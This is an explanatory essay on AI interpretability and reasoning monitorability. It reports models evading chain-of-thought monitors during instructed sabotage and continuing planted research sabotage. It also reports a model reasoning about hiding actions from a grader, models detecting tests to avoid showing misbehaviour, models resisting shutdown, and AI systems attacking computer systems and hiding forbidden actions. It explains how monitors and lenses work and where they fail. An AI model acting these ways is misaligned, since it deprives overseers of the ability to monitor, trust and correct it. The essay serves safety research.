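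In *Goal: Understand Intelligence*, Mayer proposed a more radical solution than growing intelligence through training: designing its algorithms directly. The algorithms would stay the same while the AI's model of the world changed, and people could reason about them in advance.

A commenter replied that if programmers have to type in facts like "tires are black", the project will never be finished. But if the AI learns such facts for itself, it will end up with a giant store of statements like "ENTITY 92852384 implies ENTITY 8593483", and people will have trouble finding its goals there. The commenter pointed out that current AI already has this problem. People wrote the algorithm that trains a neural network and understand it completely, but they can't read what the network has learned.

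Mayer answered that people who understood the learning algorithm could make it store knowledge in more readable forms, much as a rule against jumping around in a program makes any program easier to follow. That may be possible, but Mayer didn't yet know which properties to require. The commenter also worried that a successful design would need far less computation than current AI, so many more people could run it and governments would find it much harder to control.

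### Reasoning in words

Today's leading language models are already partly readable because they write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A transformer can do only a limited amount of computation for each token it produces, so on a long enough problem it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. That text is then part of the thinking, and people can read it without relying on the model's cooperation. But the model can do shorter pieces of reasoning without writing anything, and it may also be able to control what it writes. A chain of thought is therefore a mixture of passive and active transparency.

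In July 2025 researchers from several laboratories, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, described the ability to monitor a model's reasoning as a valuable but fragile opportunity. They urged developers to measure how well people could do this with their models, and to consider any loss of that ability when deciding how to train and release them.

OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, considerably harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which one model does a task and a second model reads the first model's reasoning and answers a question about what it did, such as whether a planted hint changed its answer. The score depends on both catching real cases and avoiding false alarms, so a monitor can't do well by flagging everything. Monitors scored lower with Astra than with Sol at most lengths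 of reasoning.

The main reason was that Astra wrote less, and sometimes nothing. When it wrote more, most of the difference disappeared. The exceptions included some health questions where information the testers added shifted Astra's answers, but its written reasoning made the answers look independent of that information.

OpenAI also tested how well models could follow instructions about their reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters or to avoid certain words. In chains of thought of about 1,000 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 16.1% of the time, and the older GPT-5.5 only 1.7%.

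These figures measure control over written reasoning, not concealment. When told to alternate capital and small letters, Astra worked through a physics problem in text that looks ridiculous but is readable. More worryingly, when asked which official people knew as the "masked man on the white horse" and told to think about anything else, Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and still gave the right answer. It evidently didn't need to write anything down to answer. Astra could do far more tasks than earlier models when OpenAI prevented it from reasoning in writing.

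OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning it needed inside unrelated text, so misbehaviour hard enough to need reasoning should still leave traces. When testers told Astra to carry out sabotage secretly, it was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at getting past monitors that saw only its reasoning. A sensitive monitor that also saw its actions caught nearly every case, although OpenAI's production system sometimes did not rate the sabotage urgent enough to alert the company's security team.

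OpenAI doesn't know why this happened. It is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the content of the reasoning during training, and that changes in architecture did not cause it. Astra's control over its reasoning grew during reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and this growth was correlated with its greater ability to work without writing.

OpenAI released Astra because it behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol, even though its reasoning was harder to monitor. The stronger reading of the understandability principle is about this choice. On 54,218 tasks that OpenAI recreated from its employees' work, a monitor flagged Astra 34 times for serious misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol 73 times. Those counts are reassuring only if the monitor could still tell what Astra was doing. OpenAI has said that beyond some limit it will not accept further losses in monitoring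 without new ways of showing that a model's alignment carries over to new situations.

Anthropic had found similar problems in Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave to selected organisations in April 2026. In one test, Anthropic started the model partway through a task in which it had already taken small steps to compromise research. According to *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*, the model continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, compared with 3% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. When it continued, it was much more likely than the earlier models to act in ways that didn't match its written reasoning.

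*Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of Anthropic's findings, reports that in a few training episodes the model reasoned about how a grader would score its work, and in one case about how to hide certain actions from the grader, without writing any of this down. Anthropic examined the model's internals and found that, in about 29% of the transcripts from its main behavioural tests, the model privately considered that it might be in a test.

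## Does studying AI systems after training give enough understanding?

In 2021, Yudkowsky complained that nobody could find GPT-3's medical knowledge or make the model apply it. He wanted researchers to tackle both problems by working on the model's internals, and was less hopeful about looking for "external forces" that would make a black box think more about healthcare.

Developers have since made language models much better at giving health advice, mostly by training them further, which is an external force. This resolved much of the second half of the complaint without anyone finding out where in the models the knowledge was. The first half remained, and Yudkowsky and Soares summed it up in their 2025 book by describing AIs as "grown, not crafted".

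Yudkowsky wished somebody could spend a billion dollars on interpretability, but he didn't expect it to solve the problem. He thought some idea of what a system was thinking would give people "a couple of warning lights" before they went ahead anyway and died. He also expected these warnings to stop once an AI could hide its thoughts from interpretability tools without the tools detecting its intention to hide them. Hubinger thought a team had already lost if its model was actively trying to fool the tools, so he wanted teams to use them earlier, during training.

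Amodei was more hopeful in April 2025. He recalled that for decades most people had thought it impossible to see how these models work, and credited Olah with one of the first systematic attempts. He set Anthropic the goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. Meeting that goal would provide very good warnings, but it wouldn't prove that a model was safe, because some problems could still be missed.

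### Are neural networks easier to read than people thought?

A neural network consists of many small units called neurons, each of which computes a single number. A neuron "fires" when its number is large, and the obvious way to study a neuron is to look at what makes it fire. This gave confusing results in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, where one neuron fired for both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

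The usual explanation was superposition. A network that needs to represent more concepts than it has neurons would store unrelated concepts on the same neurons, in more or less arbitrary combinations. If so, people have to separate the concepts before they can read the network. The standard tool for this is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the first one's activity as a long list of "features". Only a few features are active at a time, and researchers hope that each stands for one concept.

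In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this explanation was mostly wrong. He had helped find the original evidence for superposition. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised MIT Technology Review's report on the essay, he now thinks the car-and-cat neuron was responding to a V shape that cars and cats share.

Cammarata believes that most neurons with apparently unrelated functions developed the new ones from earlier ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think the combination was arbitrary.

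His percentages measure different things. In the original InceptionV1, he and his colleagues found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer. In a version with an improved architecture but the same size and training data, he found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. For Qwen3-32B, a much larger language model, he counted each neuron's positive and negative outputs separately, as "poles", because the two can mean different things. He estimated that about 90% of poles have one main function and another 7% have two related functions, while 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons interpretable by the project's most generous measure.

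Cammarata warned against treating the Qwen figures as precise. They depend on what counts as one job for a neuron and on how weak a response can be and still count. For example, a neuron that fires strongly for the Titanic fires weakly for other voyages and for steam engines.

*Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture much.

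Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's 0.01% are compatible, because people can know what most neurons respond to and still understand little of how the model works. As a simplified example, suppose people can label 90% of neurons, the unlabelled ones are scattered at random, and following a computation requires a label for every neuron in it. People could then follow about 35% of computations that use ten neurons (0.9¹⁰), and about 0.003% of those that use 100. Real computations are easier to follow than this, since a person can often guess what a missing part does, and Hilton's estimate may not rest on any such calculation.

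Potts's objection has weakened since October. In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) reported in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that people can concisely describe what neurons do and predict when they will fire. Cammarata co-wrote the paper, so it isn't independent support. The paper also found that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one kind of model made its predictions only 2.9% worse, a result testingthewaters (2026) highlighted in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*. In the same post, testingthewaters regretted that outsiders can't tell whether the techniques work on the laboratories' private models.

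More independent evidence came from a fellowship programme at Anthropic. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at both what makes each neuron fire and what it adds to a model's output. One neuron in a Llama model fires for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for the Gospel of John. In both cases it makes the model more likely to write "John", though it looks like superposition if you consider only what makes it fire. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

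Shone and Dunlap also partly answered the first half of Yudkowsky's complaint. They found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so a fact has no single location. But those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so people can still interpret how the model represents it.

Cammarata therefore seems to be right that individual neurons are much easier to understand than most researchers believed. That doesn't show that anyone can combine what we learn about neurons to explain a whole model, and the two best-known teams working on this have scaled back their efforts.

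### Why two laboratories changed direction

In December 2025 Nanda's team announced that it had given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says the team was disappointed by the progress of such work, both its own and other people's. The team now chooses a safety problem, finds a measurable task that stands in for it, and tries the simplest methods first.

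The team's main evidence was its experience with sparse autoencoders, which it had spent much of 2024 improving. Replacing a model's activity with the autoencoder's version of it loses some of the activity, and the team saw no sign that this error would go away. It had measured progress by how small the error was, but didn't know how small was small enough. It learned more from tests on practical tasks. For example, it had predicted that detectors built from the autoencoder's features would work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. The autoencoders were still good at finding things nobody had thought to look for.

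The team's favourite example of the new approach came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a misbehaviour rate of 0% on Anthropic's existing alignment tests, largely because it could tell they were tests. Researchers measured how the model's internal activity differed between a prompt that suggested a test and one that didn't, then subtracted that difference while the model ran. The misbehaviour rate rose to about 8%. This simple method did better than sparse autoencoders, and the researchers understood very little of what was happening inside the model.

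The 8% should be interpreted cautiously, because subtracting something from a model's internal activity could make it behave worse for reasons unrelated to tests. Google DeepMind acknowledged that ruling this out is a core difficulty. Even so, the experiment gave Anthropic a good reason not to trust the 0%.

One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that researchers who insist on a quick, foreseeable payoff will miss the most important discoveries. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the uses of their theories before they had them. The commenter also thought that much of AI safety research no longer aspired to solve the alignment problem. Another commenter replied that most progress comes from modest improvements, which could reduce the risk substantially. They disagree about whether partial understanding is enough to prevent a disaster, and the success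 with Sonnet 4.5 can't show which of them is right.

Anthropic's team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026 in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). Lindsey wrote that the team had mainly aimed to understand models' mechanisms fully, but now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey stressed how badly Anthropic needs interpretability now, whereas Google DeepMind had stressed disappointing progress.

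One reason is that models are doing more of their thinking without writing it down, and Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much more capable of this than its predecessors. Another is that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to hide actions they weren't allowed to take. Anthropic wants to know why, and the answer often depends on what the model was thinking at the time.

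### How the Jacobian lens works

Anthropic's Jacobian lens, published in July 2026, is a tool for reading such thoughts. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes how it works. For each token it processes, a language model keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. The model's layers read and update this list one after another. After the last layer, a fixed table of numbers, W, converts the list into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary, and the model uses these scores to pick the next token.

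An older tool, the logit lens, applies W to the list at an earlier layer to see what the model would output if it stopped there. The result is often nonsense because early layers record information in a different form. The Jacobian lens translates the list before applying W.

To build the translation for a layer ℓ, researchers work out how a tiny change to each number in the list h at that layer would change the final list, both for the current token and for later ones. They average the results over many positions in a thousand pieces of text:

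J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), for all t′ ≥ t.

Here t is the token position where the change happens, and t′ is the position where its effect appears. To see what the model is thinking at some moment, they multiply the current list by J(ℓ), rescale the result, apply W, and read off the highest-scoring tokens.

The averaging is meant to separate the concepts a model represents from how it uses them in a particular prompt. Suppose a prompt tells the model to answer "yes" if a story is about a dog. There, the internal activity for "dog" makes the word "yes" more likely. Across a thousand ordinary texts, the same activity mostly makes "dog" more likely, so the lens gives "dog". Anthropic's plainer account describes the words the lens gives as ones Claude could say if asked, even if it isn't saying them now.

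When researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it wrote only the numbers, but the lens showed "halfway" and "done" as it counted. In a model that Anthropic had trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick".

A word could appear in the lens without affecting what the model does, so the researchers also interfered with the activity behind the words, which gives much better evidence than the words alone. When they suppressed this activity, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. In some safety tests, the lens showed words like "fake" and "fictional", and removing the corresponding activity could bring out malicious behaviour that the model had not shown before.

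The lens has serious limits. It can find only concepts that correspond to single tokens, although extensions cover some longer phrases. Its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model's layers. It also can't read most of what the model represents, including a great deal of automatic processing, so a model could automatically do something harmful without any telltale word appearing in the lens's output.

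In 2021, Cotra worried that interpretability tools wouldn't work when a model used concepts people don't have. The lens doesn't solve this problem, because it describes everything in words people already use. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic requested from an outsider, likewise distinguishes what the lens measures from the space the model thinks in, which the lens only approximates.

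Other researchers have tested and improved the method. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* describes an unsuccessful attempt to reproduce it on a small model from 2019, which may have had little silent reasoning to find. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions in the text add enough noise to spoil the average. They sorted the model's activity into clusters, computed a separate translation for each, and learned which clusters to ignore. The resulting lens was better at finding the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

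Anthropic has also tried to get explanations longer than a word. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that describes a model's internal activity in ordinary language. These descriptions are easier to read than a list of tokens, but they can be fluent and still wrong, so people have to test them too.

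### How much understanding would be enough?

A commenter on *Transparency Trichotomy* objected that nobody has defined "understanding a model" well enough to optimise for it, or to know when to stop studying a model. The same objection applies to these tools.

ARC has tried to supply a definition by measuring how much an explanation reduces surprise:

total surprise = surprise in the explanation + surprise that remains.

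Suppose a program prints 0 for each of 1,000 inputs. To someone who expected each output to be 0 or 1 with equal probability, this is 1,000 bits of surprise. Then somebody notices that the program's last step multiplies everything by zero. If stating this takes 20 bits, the total of explanation plus remaining surprise falls to 20 bits, because the outputs are no longer surprising. A table of all 1,000 outputs would also remove the surprise, but the table takes 1,000 bits, so it doesn't explain anything.

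By this standard, labels for neurons count as understanding only to the extent that they make the model's behaviour less surprising. The standard seems right and gives people a number to improve, but they still have to find the explanation, which is the hard part for a large language model.

How much understanding is enough depends on what people want to do. Detecting some of a model's faults takes much less understanding than explaining why it did a particular thing, and ruling out dangerous behaviour takes far more than either.

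Current methods can detect some faults. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what the objective was. The team that could only chat with the model failed, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2025). But a team with access to the training data found the objective without using a sparse autoencoder, so interpretability was not the only way to succeed.

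In a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that individual neurons helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours. They also examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about hacking. Most of these training methods seemed to have hidden the knowledge instead of removing it. But neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than ordinary classifiers trained on labelled examples.

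Researchers can explain some of a model's actions. A good explanation lets them predict what would have changed the action, and they can then test that prediction. Google DeepMind did this for models that resisted being shut down, by looking for the smallest change to the prompt that would stop the resistance. Experiments inside a model are harder to interpret because of an effect called self-repair. When researchers disable one part, other parts may take over its job, which makes the disabled part look less important than it was. Anthropic now relies on interpretability to investigate real incidents, but nobody can yet count on getting a full explanation of a given action.

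No current method can rule out dangerous behaviour. Nanda told Wiblin in an interview that he saw no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AIs are thinking. *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* quotes his explanation that there were too many complexities to give "the kind of robust guarantees that some people want".

The interview came before Cammarata's essay, but Cammarata's figures wouldn't provide a guarantee either. A model with a million neurons has two million poles, and if people don't understand 2–4% of them, 40,000 to 80,000 poles remain unexplained.

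Amodei's goal of detecting most problems is less demanding than a guarantee, but it will be hard to tell when Anthropic has reached it. When colleagues have planted ten faults in a model, auditors can work out what share of them they found. But if they find nine faults in a model that nobody tampered with, there may be one more or a hundred, and the faults they missed may be the ones their tools are worst at finding.
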